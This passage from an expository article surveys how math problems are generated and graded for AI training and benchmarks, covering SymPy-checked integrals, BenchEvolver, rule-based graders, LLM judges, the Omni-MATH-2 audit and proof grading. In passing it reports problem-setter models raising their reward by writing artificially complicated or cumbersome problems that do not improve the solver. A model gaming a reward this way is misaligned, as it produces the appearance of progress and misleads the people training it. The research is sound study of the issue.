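The reward explains the order. The average reward is the valid share multiplied by the solver's failure rate on valid problems, which on these figures comes to 0.20 at the start, 0.38 at step 50 and 0.62 at step 200. When seven in ten pairs were invalid, the setter could raise its reward most by giving correct answers. Once two-thirds were valid, it could still raise its reward substantially by making the problems harder.

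The exact checker also lets the system keep problems that majority voting would lose. Valid integrals that the solver failed in all ten attempts made up 4.6% of the generated candidates in the first round, 7.0% in the second and 8.7% in the third. The solver cannot learn from these problems, because the algorithm learns by comparing attempts and has nothing to compare when all fail. Lai and colleagues instead used them as a test, giving 500 from each round to Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, and report that the problems challenged the larger models too.

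Over three rounds, the solver's pass rate on a set of competition integrals rose from 28.8% to 51.0%. Ordinary reinforcement learning, without a trained setter, reached 38.8%, and R-Zero peaked at 31.9%. Most of the gain came early, with the second round adding 2.9 points across all the integral benchmarks and the third adding 0.8.

### What the judge can and cannot support

After the first round, the solver trained on checked integrals was 4.3 points ahead of ordinary reinforcement learning (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.8). In general mathematics, where a judge does the checking, the lead was 1.4 points (0.9 to 1.9). This comparison does not show that using a judge caused the smaller lead, because the two experiments cover different mathematics and use different seeds and benchmarks. The full results also differ in the number of rounds, three for integrals and one for general mathematics.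 The intervals do not include variation between training runs. A proper test would train on integrals twice, once with SymPy as the checker and once with a judge.

The design of the judged experiment is more informative, because Lai and colleagues had to restrict the problems. The setter starts from seed problems that the base model already solves at least 75% of the time. Its instructions require one extra inference beyond the seed and forbid a new theorem, a new division into cases or a substantially larger construction. The complete solution must fit in eight sentences and 300 words.

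DeepSeek V3.2 judges each pair during the setter's training by answering five yes-or-no questions: whether the problem is well posed, whether the solution is correct, whether the final answer is complete, whether the problem still resembles the seed, and whether it is more than a trivial copy. The system drops candidates for solver training if their pass rate is below 10%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then rechecks the rest.

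That floor applies to the integrals as well, but an integral below it still has a certified answer and can go into a test set. For a judged problem that no attempt solves, the builder can rely only on the judge's verdict.

All these limits make the judge's work easier, because a strong model can follow each line of a short solution that uses familiar theorems, or work out the solution again. The limits also keep the problems fairly easy. The general-mathematics examples include counting the square divisors of 10! and factoring 12*x*⁴ − 27, both of which a frontier model could do without difficulty.

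Loosening the limits would probably make the judge less reliable. In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's o3-mini to rate the correctness of the reference answers in MATH, which they assumed were all correct. The ratings were slightly lower for harder problems. The judge also wrote longer analyses of those problems, and once they controlled for length, difficulty no longer had a significant effect on the ratings. They argue that a longer analysis gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. The correlation between difficulty and rating was weak, but it is some evidence that a judge's true acceptance rate falls as valid problems get harder.

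The experiment also leaves open how well the judged version would work at the frontier. Both judges were far stronger than the 4-billion-parameter model that wrote the problems, but a builder who wants problems that defeat the best available model has no stronger model to act as judge.

Validity is also only part of what the builder wants. One of the challenge problems that Lai and colleagues list concerns a triangle with angles *A*, *B* and *C*. The seed gives two facts,

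$$\tan\frac{B-C}{2}\tan\frac A2=\frac1{29},\qquad \tan\frac{C-A}{2}\tan\frac B2=\frac1{27},$$

and asks for tan((*A* − *B*)/2) tan(*C*/2). By the law of tangents, the first expression equals (*b* − *c*)/(*b* + *c*), where *a*, *b* and *c* are the sides opposite the three angles, and the others follow the same pattern. The two facts therefore fix the sides in the ratio 13 : 15 : 14, and the answer is (13 − 15)/(13 + 15) = −1/14.

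To make the problem harder, the setter added the condition *a*/13 = *b*/15. This follows from the two original conditions, so the problem is still valid, but it gives the answer in one line and makes the original conditions unnecessary. The new problem is easier than its seed for anyone who knows the law of tangents. But the small solver failed every sampled attempt, so by pass rate the problem counted as very hard. The judge would not have caught this under its instructions, which cover only validity and the relation to the seed, and explicitly do not require the new problem to be harder.

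### Starting from the solution

The integrals are easy to certify because the setter begins with the answer. *BenchEvolver* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to programming problems. Each problem has a statement, a reference program and a set of hidden tests, and a response is correct if it passes every test. A language model first rewrites the reference program so that the old method no longer suffices. It then writes a new statement and test inputs to fit, and the system runs the new program to obtain the expected outputs. Because the program is written first, the new problem already has a working solution. If the model wrote the statement first, someone would still have to find out whether the problem has an answer and what it is.

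One of their examples starts from a problem called Copy Arrays. Given a list of numbers and a permitted range for each position, the task is to count the lists that stay within the ranges and have the same differences between neighbours as the original. Every such list is the original with a constant *d* added to every number. Each range confines *d* to an interval, so a program only has to find where the intervals overlap.

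The new version replaces differences with XOR, an operation on binary numbers that gives 1 wherever two digits differ and 0 wherever they agree. There is still one unknown, *x*, and at each position *x* XOR *p* must lie within a range, for a known number *p*. But the permitted values of *x* may no longer form an interval. If *p* is 2 and the range runs from 1 to 2, then *x* can be 0 or 3 but not 1 or 2. The old method therefore fails, and a solver has to count the possibilities one binary digit at a time. Wu and colleagues report that models solved the original in eight out of eight attempts and the new version in four out of eight.

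#### The cross-check

The main danger in this method is that the statement and the program may describe different problems. To catch this, the system has a second, brute-force program written from the statement alone, which tries every possibility. A language model that also sees only the statement works out the sample outputs. If the reference program, the brute-force program and the model disagree, the system tries to repair whichever seems to be at fault, and it discards the problem if three repairs don't resolve the disagreement. The brute-force program then also runs on the hidden tests whose inputs are small enough.

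Brute force is a good cross-check because a slow, simple method is unlikely to contain the same mistake as a clever one. But it is too slow for large inputs, so the expected outputs there depend on the reference program alone. It also fails to expose an ambiguous problem statement if both programs implement the same interpretation. Execution therefore certifies what the reference program computes, while the evidence that this matches the problem statement is the two programs' agreement on smaller inputs.

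#### Validity and difficulty

With GPT-5.4-mini writing the problems, 97.7% of those that the system accepted were valid, compared with 79.3% when the same model wrote the statement first. The system also produced at least one accepted problem from 45 of 65 seeds, up from 29. The order of construction may not explain all of the improvement, because the full system also gives the generator a record of earlier successes and failures, and without that record validity was 86.2%. These rates rest on judged labels, since a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, decided which accepted problems were valid.

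*BenchEvolver* also covers scientific programming, where brute force is seldom possible, so it uses a weaker check. Validity there ranged from 88.9% to 98.2%, depending on the generator.

The problems also became much harder. For a published benchmark, people reviewed the new problems and eight models attempted them.

| Source problems | Average pass rate on the originals | Average pass rate on the new versions |
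|---|---|---|
| Medium | 96.5% | 69.6% |
| Hard | 87.0% | 45.7% |

Selection accounts for some of this drop. For the hard set, the system started from problems that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always solved, and it accepted only new versions on which the two models did worse. Results from models not used in the selection are a fairer measure, but they vary. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 83.7% to 23.2%, while Qwen-3.7-Max fell only from 74.4% to 58.6%.

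The added difficulty doesn't seem to come from less clear wording. Six expert competitive programmers compared original and new problems without knowing which were which, and on average they rated the new ones clearer, at 4.83 out of 5 against 4.45. Their median difficulty estimate, on the scale of the competition site Codeforces, rose from 1125 for the original problems to 2100 for the new ones, roughly from a beginner's problem to one for a strong competitor.

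Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the hard set, but its own score still fell from 96.5% to 56.8% on it. A model can thus produce problems that it often fails to solve, without a stronger model to supply the answers, because it chooses the solution before writing the problem. This is the main advantage over the judged version of Lai and colleagues' method, which relied on stronger models to confirm the answers. The benchmark still excluded problems with a combined pass rate below 5% because they might be degenerate, even though it had executable answers and human reviewers.

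These results are for programming, but the approach should carry over to mathematics wherever a program can compute the answer, as in counting, number theory and finite optimization. In *Adaptive Problem Generation via Symbolic Representations*, Yeo, Jeon and colleagues (2026) use a similar method to produce training problems for small models. They represent a word problem as variables and constraints and modify those instead of the text. A program can then solve the changed constraints, but somebody still has to make sure that the new wording matches them. For a theorem whose proof is the answer, there is usually no program to run and modify.

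### Certified problems that are not worth solving

SymPy can reject a correct pair because it fails to recognise two expressions as equal, and no program can get every such comparison right. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can always decide whether an expression built from functions such as polynomials, sines, exponentials and absolute values equals zero everywhere.

In self-play, a correct pair that SymPy fails to recognise gets the same zero reward as a nonsensical one, so the setter learns to keep to forms that SymPy handles well. A builder can recover some of these pairs by evaluating both expressions at many random points and accepting the pair if the values agree. This reintroduces a small rate of false acceptances, because two different functions can agree very closely at the points tested.

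A certified problem can also be hard only because it is cumbersome. Over the three rounds, the average size of Lai and colleagues' valid integrals grew from 24 to 44 components, counting each operation, variable and constant. Size alone doesn't make a problem bad, but one of their challenge examples shows what can happen. It asks for an antiderivative of

$$e^{\sqrt[3]{x}}\left[x^{-2/3}q\ln x+\frac{3q}{x}+2\left(x^{-1/3}-x^{-2/3}\right)\ln x\right],\qquad q=x^{2/3}-2x^{1/3}+2,$$

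slightly tidied here. The setter took its seed, 3*q* times the exponential, multiplied it by ln *x*, and wrote out the product rule without simplifying. The first and third terms in the bracket add up to just ln *x*. A person who collects them has a much shorter problem, and one who recognises the product rule can read off the answer. The solver failed in every sampled attempt, and the checker was right to accept the pair, but the failures probably say more about the solver's algebra than about its grasp of integration.

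In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found the same drift even with stronger certification. Their setter writes theorems in Lean, and Lean checks the solver's proofs. Over long training runs, the setter still learned to raise its reward by writing artificially complicated statements that did not improve the solver.

Their remedy brings back a judge for a different purpose. In this third role, the language model scores each new problem for how clean and natural it is and how relevant it is to target problems that the solver has yet to solve. After 200 rounds, a model with 7 billion parameters solved more of the targets than a model with 671 billion parameters did in four attempts at each. The judge never decides whether a proof is correct, so a misjudged problem may waste some of the solver's effort on a dull or irrelevant theorem, but it doesn't add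 a false proof to the training data as a correct one.

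## Grading final answers against a reference

Even when a problem is valid and its reference answer is right, a grader has to decide whether a response gives that answer. The grader extracts the final answer from the response, normalises it by putting it into a standard form, and tests whether the result is equivalent to the reference.

Errors in extracting the final answer from a model's response cause many wrong grading labels. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) gives an example in which the reference answer was a list of four number pairs. The model found all four but put each in its own answer box, and a strict program marked the answer wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, reports that the extraction method alone can shift a model's score on MATH by up to ten points.

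Normalisation removes differences that don't matter, such as extra spaces or two typesetting commands for the same fraction, but only the ones the programmer thought of. A grader described in *Auditing the Judge* (2026) treats three ways of typesetting ½ as one answer, but counts ½ and 0.5 as different.

A program can test whether an answer is equivalent to the reference by simplifying the difference between the two expressions or by comparing their values at many points, as it can for generated integrals. The symbolic test may reject a correct answer, while the numerical test may accept a wrong one. *ERBench* (2026), a test of programs that look for formulas in data, uses a version of each. Its symbolic check took 2.55 seconds on average, and its numerical check took 0.03 seconds.

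A check can also fail to finish. The checker in *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) therefore has four possible outcomes: the equation holds, it does not hold, the program cannot evaluate it, or time runs out. Many graders have only two outcomes, right and wrong, and mark an answer wrong if they cannot parse it.

### What rules get wrong

A grader built from such rules is an exact checker, and its usual mistake is to reject a correct answer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 8,000 responses to problems from four mathematical training sets. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled whether each response matched the reference, and people checked a sample of 1,000 labels and found them reliable. When three widely used rule-based graders were tested on responses from one strong solver, more than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. But they accepted only 86%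 of the correct answers on average, and 78% on one of the harder sets.

The rule-based grader also accepted a smaller share of correct answers as solvers got stronger. Huang, Zeng and colleagues say this is because the problems that only strong solvers can do tend to have more complicated answers. Such a grader may therefore understate progress most for the best models.

Whether a grader accepts a correct answer depends heavily on its configuration. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that rewrote reference answers in forms certified to be mathematically identical. Four configurations of common graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, and two configurations of the same library gave different verdicts on half of them.

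False acceptances are rarer. The same audit found a grader that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger. A tolerance of one part in 10,000 would have this effect. That tolerance is harmless for a measured quantity, but in a counting problem, an answer that is off by one usually means the solver forgot a case.

Rule-based graders have more trouble when the answer is an equation, a set, a matrix or a piecewise function. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) studied such answers with Math-Verify, a popular grader built on SymPy. It rejected −4*in* because the reference was −4*ni*, and an infinite product because the response called the index *m* instead of *n*.

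Aggarwal and colleagues then had two annotators label answers on which Math-Verify disagreed with a strong judge, OpenAI's o3. They started from 100 disagreements in each direction and kept the 168 on which the annotators agreed. Of these, o3 was right on 158 and Math-Verify on ten. The sample leaves out every answer on which Math-Verify and o3 agreed, so it doesn't show how often Math-Verify is wrong overall. The published precision and recall imply that its 158 errors were 70 wrong rejections and 88 wrong acceptances. The high precision that Huang, Zeng and colleagues found on mostly short answers may not carry over to complex ones.

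### Lightweight and strong judges

A judge can skip most of this programming, since it can read an answer in any form. Models vary greatly in how well they compare answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues gave several small judges the responses that Math-Verify had rejected, about 17% of which were correct. A general-purpose model with 1.5 billion parameters accepted 54% of the correct responses, but a third of the responses it accepted were wrong. A model of the same size trained for grading accepted 86% of the correct responses, and a tenth of those it accepted were wrong.

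The direction of the errors also varies, so a builder can't assume that small judges are either lenient or strict. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on 500 problems from MATH, while a rule-based grader accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. In another, a trained scoring model accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

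Strong judges make fewer mistakes of both kinds. On the 168 disputed answers, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human labels 95% of the time, compared with 83% for the small trained judge. When strong judges accept a wrong answer, it is typically because they grade too leniently. *Hybrid Reinforcement* reports that o3 gave credit for a set of solutions that was only partly correct, which a rule comparing it with the reference set would have rejected.

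The choice of grader can greatly affect how well a model performs after training. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two collections of problems, using each of three graders to supply the reward. The table gives the model's average score on a group of benchmarks after training. Its average before training was 13.3.

| Grader supplying the reward | Trained on mostly short, numerical answers | Trained on complex mathematical objects |
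|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| Small trained judge | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The three graders gave nearly the same result on short answers. On complex ones, the small judge left the model worse than when it started, even though its 83% agreement with people might have looked adequate.

Builders often combine the methods by applying rules first and having a judge review only the answers the rules reject. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) grades research-level problems this way. Its judge decides whether a competent mathematician would accept the rejected answer as having the same content as the reference. Huang, Zeng and colleagues found that a small judge in this role added about three percentage points to the share of correct answers accepted, while more than 98% of accepted answers were still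 correct.

Running the judge only on answers that the rules reject takes little compute and avoids using it on the easy cases, where small judges sometimes reason their way to a wrong verdict. But the judge can then only turn rejections into acceptances, so it cannot correct the rules when they accept a wrong answer, such as one that is off by one.

### Omni-MATH and its judge

The best-documented case of a judge failing at this task involves Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems that Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) gathered from competition websites and a problem-solving forum. In a sample of 200 problems, 34 had answers in words and another 18 had answers made up of functions or several formulas, so rules alone could not grade every answer.

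Gao and colleagues compared a rule-based grading program with GPT-4o as a grader, using one answer from OpenAI's o1-mini to each problem. The program rejected 545 answers that GPT-4o accepted, and accepted 66 that GPT-4o rejected. In 30 of those 66 cases, the program could read neither the answer nor the reference and treated the two blanks as a match.

GPT-4o was the more reliable grader but cost money to run. Gao and colleagues therefore trained Omni-Judge, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to reproduce GPT-4o's verdicts, using about 17,600 of them as examples. On verdicts held back from training, Omni-Judge's output matched GPT-4o's 91% of the time and ranked the tested models in the same order. On 100 responses labelled by graduate students, GPT-4o's verdicts matched the students' labels on 98 and Omni-Judge's on 86.

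Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, audited all 4,428 problems in Omni-MATH. A mathematician read the set twice, checking whether each statement was legible, whether it gave enough information to solve the problem, and whether a judge could grade a response by comparing final answers. The team edited 647 statements (14.6%), for example by restoring missing figures or multiple-choice options. They tagged 247 problems (5.6%) as unsuitable for ordinary grading. Of these, 115 asked for a proof, 54 asked for an estimate, 61 depended on an image and 25 were degenerate, such as duplicates or empty entries. A few had more than one tag. The remaining 4,181 problems form the filtered set of Omni-MATH-2, the new version.

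Five leading models of late 2025 then answered the filtered problems. Omni-Judge and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, a stronger judge that reasons before giving a verdict, both graded every response. The table's last two columns show Omni-Judge's score minus GPT-5 mini's, in percentage points, for the easiest and hardest of four difficulty tiers.

| Model | Score from GPT-5 mini | Score from Omni-Judge | Gap, easiest tier | Gap, hardest tier |
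|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.9% | 83.4% | −3.3 | −12.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.9% | 87.0% | −1.5 | +3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 83.5% | −2.3 | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 83.0% | 77.5% | −3.1 | −9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 74.9% | −2.5 | −6.7 |

Omni-Judge ranked Kimi first, with GPT-5 and Gemini nearly tied behind it. GPT-5 mini ranked Gemini first by three points. Since uniform errors leave the order unchanged, Omni-Judge's error rates must have depended on which model's answers it was grading.

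Ballon and colleagues don't identify the reason. It may be how each model writes its final answer, or how long the responses are, since Omni-Judge could process only 4,096 tokens (about 3,000 English words) in their setup. The gaps were widest in calculus, where Omni-Judge scored every model 3.0 to 11.7 points lower. Calculus answers are probably more often expressions with many equivalent forms.

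The gap between Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini widened steadily with difficulty for Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude. Omni-Judge graded GPT-5 and Kimi more strictly than GPT-5 mini did on easy problems and more leniently on the hardest. Ballon and colleagues write that the gap was largest on the hardest tier for all five models, but for GPT-5 it was just as large on the easiest.

These gaps can be small even when there are many mistakes, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-5's two scores differ by about one point, or 44 responses, but the judges disagreed on 338. So Omni-Judge must have rejected about 190 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted about 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected. If GPT-5 mini's verdicts were all correct, Omni-Judge accepted about 95% of GPT-5's right answers and 23% of its wrong ones.

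#### Which judge was wrong

Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 disagreements. They traced 14 to errors in the dataset, 11 to wrong or incomplete reference answers and three to ill-posed problems. In 84 of the others, they found that one of the judges was wrong, and it was Omni-Judge in 81 (96.4%). Usually it had failed to recognize that two answers were equal. For example, it rejected (3 + √93)/6 as the height of a cone because the reference answer was written as 1/2 + √93/6. A check in SymPy would have immediately shown that the two are equal.

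The 96.4% figure is a share of the disagreements between the two judges, not an error rate. Scaled up from the sample, it implies about 270 grading mistakes across GPT-5's 4,181 responses, or 6.5%, plus any cases where both judges were wrong. That is no worse than the 14% error rate Gao and colleagues measured on their 100 labelled responses.

The models had changed since 2024, and their scores were now closer together. In the original tests, the best model, o1-mini, scored 61%, the second scored eight points lower, and the third another 16 points below that. A judge with a fairly high error rate can still rank models correctly when the gaps are that large. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, the gaps between successive models among the five newer ones were between 1.6 and 3.7 points.

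High agreement was also easier to reach in 2024. GPT-4o solved only 30% of the problems, so a judge that rejected every response would have graded 70% of GPT-4o's responses correctly. Gao and colleagues measured most of Omni-Judge's agreement against GPT-4o's grades, so they could not have found the errors that the two judges shared.

The audit covers only two judges, with one prompt each. On the filtered problems, the mathematicians examined disagreements only on GPT-5's responses, not the disagreements on Gemini's responses that caused the change at the top of the ranking. GPT-5 mini was probably right about most of those too, but the evidence is indirect.

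Ballon and colleagues also did not systematically recheck the reference answers. They found the 11 faulty ones only because the judges disagreed. If both judges follow a wrong reference, they agree, and the error goes undetected.

### An equivalence worked by hand

Some equivalences are hard enough to be problems in themselves. One Omni-MATH problem takes a permutation *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ of the numbers from 1 to *n* and asks for the smallest possible value of the sum of min(*aᵢ*, 2*i* − 1). The reference answer is itself a sum, and GPT-5 gave a closed formula, using the symbol for rounding up. Both are correct if

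$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(n+1-i,\;2i-1)=\left\lceil\frac{n(n+1)}{3}\right\rceil .$$

Omni-Judge rejected GPT-5's answer because only one of the two expressions contained a rounding function. GPT-5 mini accepted it, partly because the reference sum appeared in GPT-5's working before the final formula. Two mathematicians, with help from five language models, confirmed that the two expressions are equal.

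We can test small cases by hand.

- For *n* = 2, the terms are min(2, 1) and min(1, 3), so the sum is 1 + 1 = 2. The formula gives 6/3 = 2.
- For *n* = 3, the terms are min(3, 1), min(2, 3) and min(1, 5), so the sum is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The formula gives 12/3 = 4.
- For *n* = 4, the terms are min(4, 1), min(3, 3), min(2, 5) and min(1, 7), so the sum is 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7. The formula gives 20/3, which rounds up to 7.

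Three matches are good evidence, because a formula chosen at random would be unlikely to pass all three, but they don't prove that the formula holds for larger *n*. The formula *n*(*n* − 1)/2 + 1 also gives 2, 4 and 7, and it correctly gives 1 for *n* = 1. At *n* = 5 it gives 11, while the sum is 1 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10, so a grader that stopped at *n* = 4 would have accepted a wrong answer.

A proof has to cover every *n*. The term 2*i* − 1 is the smaller of the two, or equal to the other, as long as 3*i* ≤ *n* + 2. Let *q* be the number of such terms, which is (*n* + 2)/3 rounded down. The first *q* terms are the odd numbers 1, 3, 5 and so on, and they add up to *q*². The remaining terms are *n* − *q*, *n* − *q* − 1 and so on down to 1. The whole sum is therefore

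$$q^2+\frac{(n-q)(n-q+1)}{2}.$$

It remains to substitute the three possible remainders when *n* is divided by 3.

- If *n* = 3*m*, then *q* = *m* and the sum is 3*m*² + *m*, which is exactly *n*(*n* + 1)/3.
- If *n* = 3*m* + 1, then *q* = *m* + 1 and the sum is 3*m*² + 3*m* + 1. Here *n*(*n* + 1)/3 is 3*m*² + 3*m* + 2/3, which rounds up to the same number.
- If *n* = 3*m* + 2, then *q* = *m* + 1 and the sum is 3*m*² + 5*m* + 2, again exactly *n*(*n* + 1)/3.

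This also shows when spot checks would be enough. For each remainder, both sides are quadratic in *m*, and two quadratics that agree at three points are identical. Checking nine values of *n*, three for each remainder, would therefore determine whether the two sides are always equal. This works only if both sides are already known to have this form, because testing values alone does not show how many are needed.

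### Final answers that defeat comparison

Ballon and colleagues found three kinds of case in which comparing a response with the stored answer gives the wrong verdict, even if the grader compares them perfectly.

#### An incomplete reference

One problem is to find all pairs of positive integers (*m*, *n*) such that *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The reference lists (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). But (9, 2) also works, because 9 · 2 − 1 = 17 and 81 + 4 = 85 = 5 · 17.

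GPT-5 answered that the solutions are exactly the infinitely many pairs with *m*² + *n*² = 5(*mn* − 1). Replacing *m* with 5*n* − *m* in any solution (*m*, *n*) gives another, because for a fixed *n* both values are roots of the same quadratic. Starting from (1, 2), this gives (9, 2). Swapping the numbers and repeating the step gives (43, 9), and so on. The stored solution proves that a pair with the smallest sum must contain a 1, and then lists those smallest pairs as if they were all the solutions.

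GPT-5 mini wrongly rejected the better answer because it followed its instruction to treat the reference as correct. Omni-Judge accepted the answer, but only because the four listed pairs were among GPT-5's solutions, which would be a poor reason if the reference were complete. In the 14 sampled disagreements caused by dataset errors, the mathematicians counted GPT-5 mini as wrong nine times and Omni-Judge five times.

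A short program that tried every pair up to 10 would have revealed the error in this reference answer before any model was graded. Gao and colleagues also tell GPT-4o, the judge, in its prompt that the reference is always correct. This instruction keeps the judge from replacing the reference with its own solution, but also from reporting that the reference is wrong.

#### An estimate with a scoring rule

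Some contests ask for a quantity that is too laborious to compute by hand and give points for coming close. One problem calls a number almost-square if it equals *a* · *b* with *a* ≤ *b* ≤ 4*a*/3, and asks how many such numbers there are up to 1,000,000. The true count *C* is 130,348, and an answer *A* earns

$$25-65\,\frac{|A-C|}{\min(A,C)}$$

points. GPT-5 answered 143,498, which is about 10% too high and earns 18.44 of the 25 points. Omni-Judge marked it incorrect because it was not equal to 130,348.

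Both judges often did this to strong estimates, and neither applied the scoring rule. They still gave the same verdict on 88% of the estimation problems, so their agreement is weak evidence that they graded correctly. The rule is a line of arithmetic, so no judge is needed once the estimate has been extracted. But the problem tests estimation only if the model has no tools, because a model that can run code can count instead.

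#### A correct refusal

In the original Omni-MATH, many problems were missing their figures. One such problem is to find the perimeter of "the figure shown" when *x* = 3. GPT-5 replied that it needed the diagram, and Omni-Judge marked this response wrong because the reference answer is 23.

GPT-5 declined in this way on 28 of the 61 problems tagged for images, and Ballon and colleagues confirmed that the text of those 28 lacked the necessary information. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 refusals incorrect, and Omni-Judge marked 27. A model that guessed would occasionally have scored a point, so this grading favours guessing over noticing that information is missing. The grader needs a third verdict for problems that should be sent back for repair.

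Across all tagged problems and all five models, the judges disagreed 176 times. Omni-Judge was wrong in 64.8% of these cases and GPT-5 mini in 6.8%. The rest were too ambiguous to decide or had no reference answer. A stronger judge therefore helps where the judges differ, but not with refusals and estimates that both judges mark as wrong.

### When a strong judge matches exact rules

Judges can be very reliable at comparing answers when the comparison is simple. Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *KCSAT-ML*, tested models on mathematics questions from the South Korean university entrance exam, with GPT-5 as the judge. To validate the judge, they also wrote rules to grade the same responses to the 227 questions with integer answers. The rules extracted an answer from 70,431 of the 95,072 responses, and the two grades matched on 99.31% of those.

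In 351 of the 483 disagreements, the judge accepted an answer that the rules rejected. Most of the errors seem to come from the rules rather than from leniency in the judge. The two disagreed on only 20 of the 44,982 responses that had a boxed answer or contained only an answer. In the other 463 disagreements, the rules had to pick out a number from the response as the final answer, and they typically picked an intermediate result from a long derivation.

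This result and the one for Omni-Judge use different measures. The figure comparable to 99.31% is the 91.9% agreement between Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini on GPT-5's responses to Omni-MATH-2. The remaining difference has several likely causes. GPT-5 is a far stronger judge than Omni-Judge. The Korean answers in the comparison are all integers, so there is almost nothing to decide once the final answer is found, whereas many Omni-MATH answers are formulas, lists or words. Olympiad problems are also harder, so comparing their answers more often takes some mathematics.

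The two studies differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them doesn't show how much each difference contributes. Aggarwal and colleagues' training results suggest that the form of the answer matters a great deal, because their three graders performed about equally well on mostly numerical answers but very differently on complex ones.

The Korean validation also leaves out the cases where a judge would be most useful, namely the 112 questions with fractions, expressions and other non-integer answers, and the quarter of responses from which the rules could not extract an answer.

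A builder can often give a hard problem an answer that is easy to grade. The permutation problem could ask for the minimum at *n* = 100, which is 3,367, and a program could grade the answer by comparing integers. The false formula that passed the checks up to *n* = 4 would give 4,951, so it would be marked wrong. But this changes the problem. Finding the best permutation for a single *n* is a standard task for optimisation software, so a model that can run code could obtain 3,367 without discovering any formula.

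## Grading proofs with language models

Integer answers are easy to grade, but a problem that asks for a proof already states the conclusion, so there is no final answer to compare against a reference.

Two different proofs show that 6 divides *n*³ − *n* for every positive whole number *n*. One factors the expression as (*n* − 1)*n*(*n* + 1), a product of three consecutive numbers, which always include a multiple of 2 and a multiple of 3. The other uses induction. The claim holds for *n* = 1, and going from *n* to *n* + 1 adds 3*n*(*n* + 1), which is a multiple of 6 because *n*(*n* + 1) is even. Both proofs are correct, so a grader can't reject one for failing to match the other.

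Suppose a response computes 0, 6, 24 and 60 for *n* = 1 to 4 and claims that the pattern continues. The conclusion is true, but the argument doesn't establish it. The same reasoning would "prove" the false formula for the permutation sum, which also matched up to *n* = 4. Or suppose a response factors the expression correctly but writes that one of the three numbers is even and *another* is a multiple of 3. That fails for 5, 6 and 7, where 6 is both. The proof still works, because a number divisible by 2 and by 3 is divisible by 6. A judge therefore has to find the flaws in a proof and decide which ones matter.

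Models often reach the right answer with an inadequate argument. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2026) asked models to solve competition problems with final answers and fully justify their solutions. On 200 responses, checking the final answer alone agreed with GPT-5.4's verdict on the whole proof only 73% of the time. In most of the disagreements, the model presumably reached the right answer without justifying it.

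### What the judge receives

In the simplest set-up, the judge receives the problem and the proof and returns only a verdict. Its accuracy then depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin et al., 2025) tested Qwen3-30B on the same 204 competition proofs with different prompts. With a general-purpose prompt, the model accepted nearly all the correct proofs, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With a stricter prompt, 58% of the proofs it accepted were correct, but it rejected 13% of the correct proofs.

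Training on expert-labelled proofs had a similar effect. Under a third prompt, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54%. Mahdavi and colleagues then tested the trained judge on solutions to final-answer problems, half of them right and half wrong. There the share rose only from 60% to 63%, which is within the noise. They suspect that the judge had mostly learned to recognise bad style, such as missing justifications, and not to follow the mathematics better.

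#### A reference proof and a marking scheme

A builder can also give the judge a correct proof, or a marking scheme (a rubric) that lists the points for each part. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They produced 48 candidate solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad by planting errors in the reference solutions, each meant to incur a particular deduction in the marking scheme. Experts marked the solutions from 0 to 7.

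The study measures agreement by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for identical marks and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. This measure counts a four-point disagreement sixteen times as heavily as a one-point disagreement. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.76. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and came within one point 85% of the time. When given the reference and the marking scheme, every model in the main comparison scored below 0.70, which some educational researchers treat as acceptable for automated marking. Without them, the best model reached 0.53.

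This design probably overstates how much a reference proof helps a judge. The candidate solutions are altered copies of the reference, so the judge can look for places where the two texts differ. A model's own proof may take a different route, and then the judge still has to follow every step. Some smaller models, including GPT-5 mini, did worse with the extra material because they often failed to follow the reference solution and invented content.

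Mahdavi and colleagues found that adding a rubric to the prompt raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct only from 23% to 24% on their 204 proofs. On the final-answer problems, the same change raised the share from 60% to 92%, but the rubric there was the answer itself, so the judge only had to compare two results.

#### Marking each step

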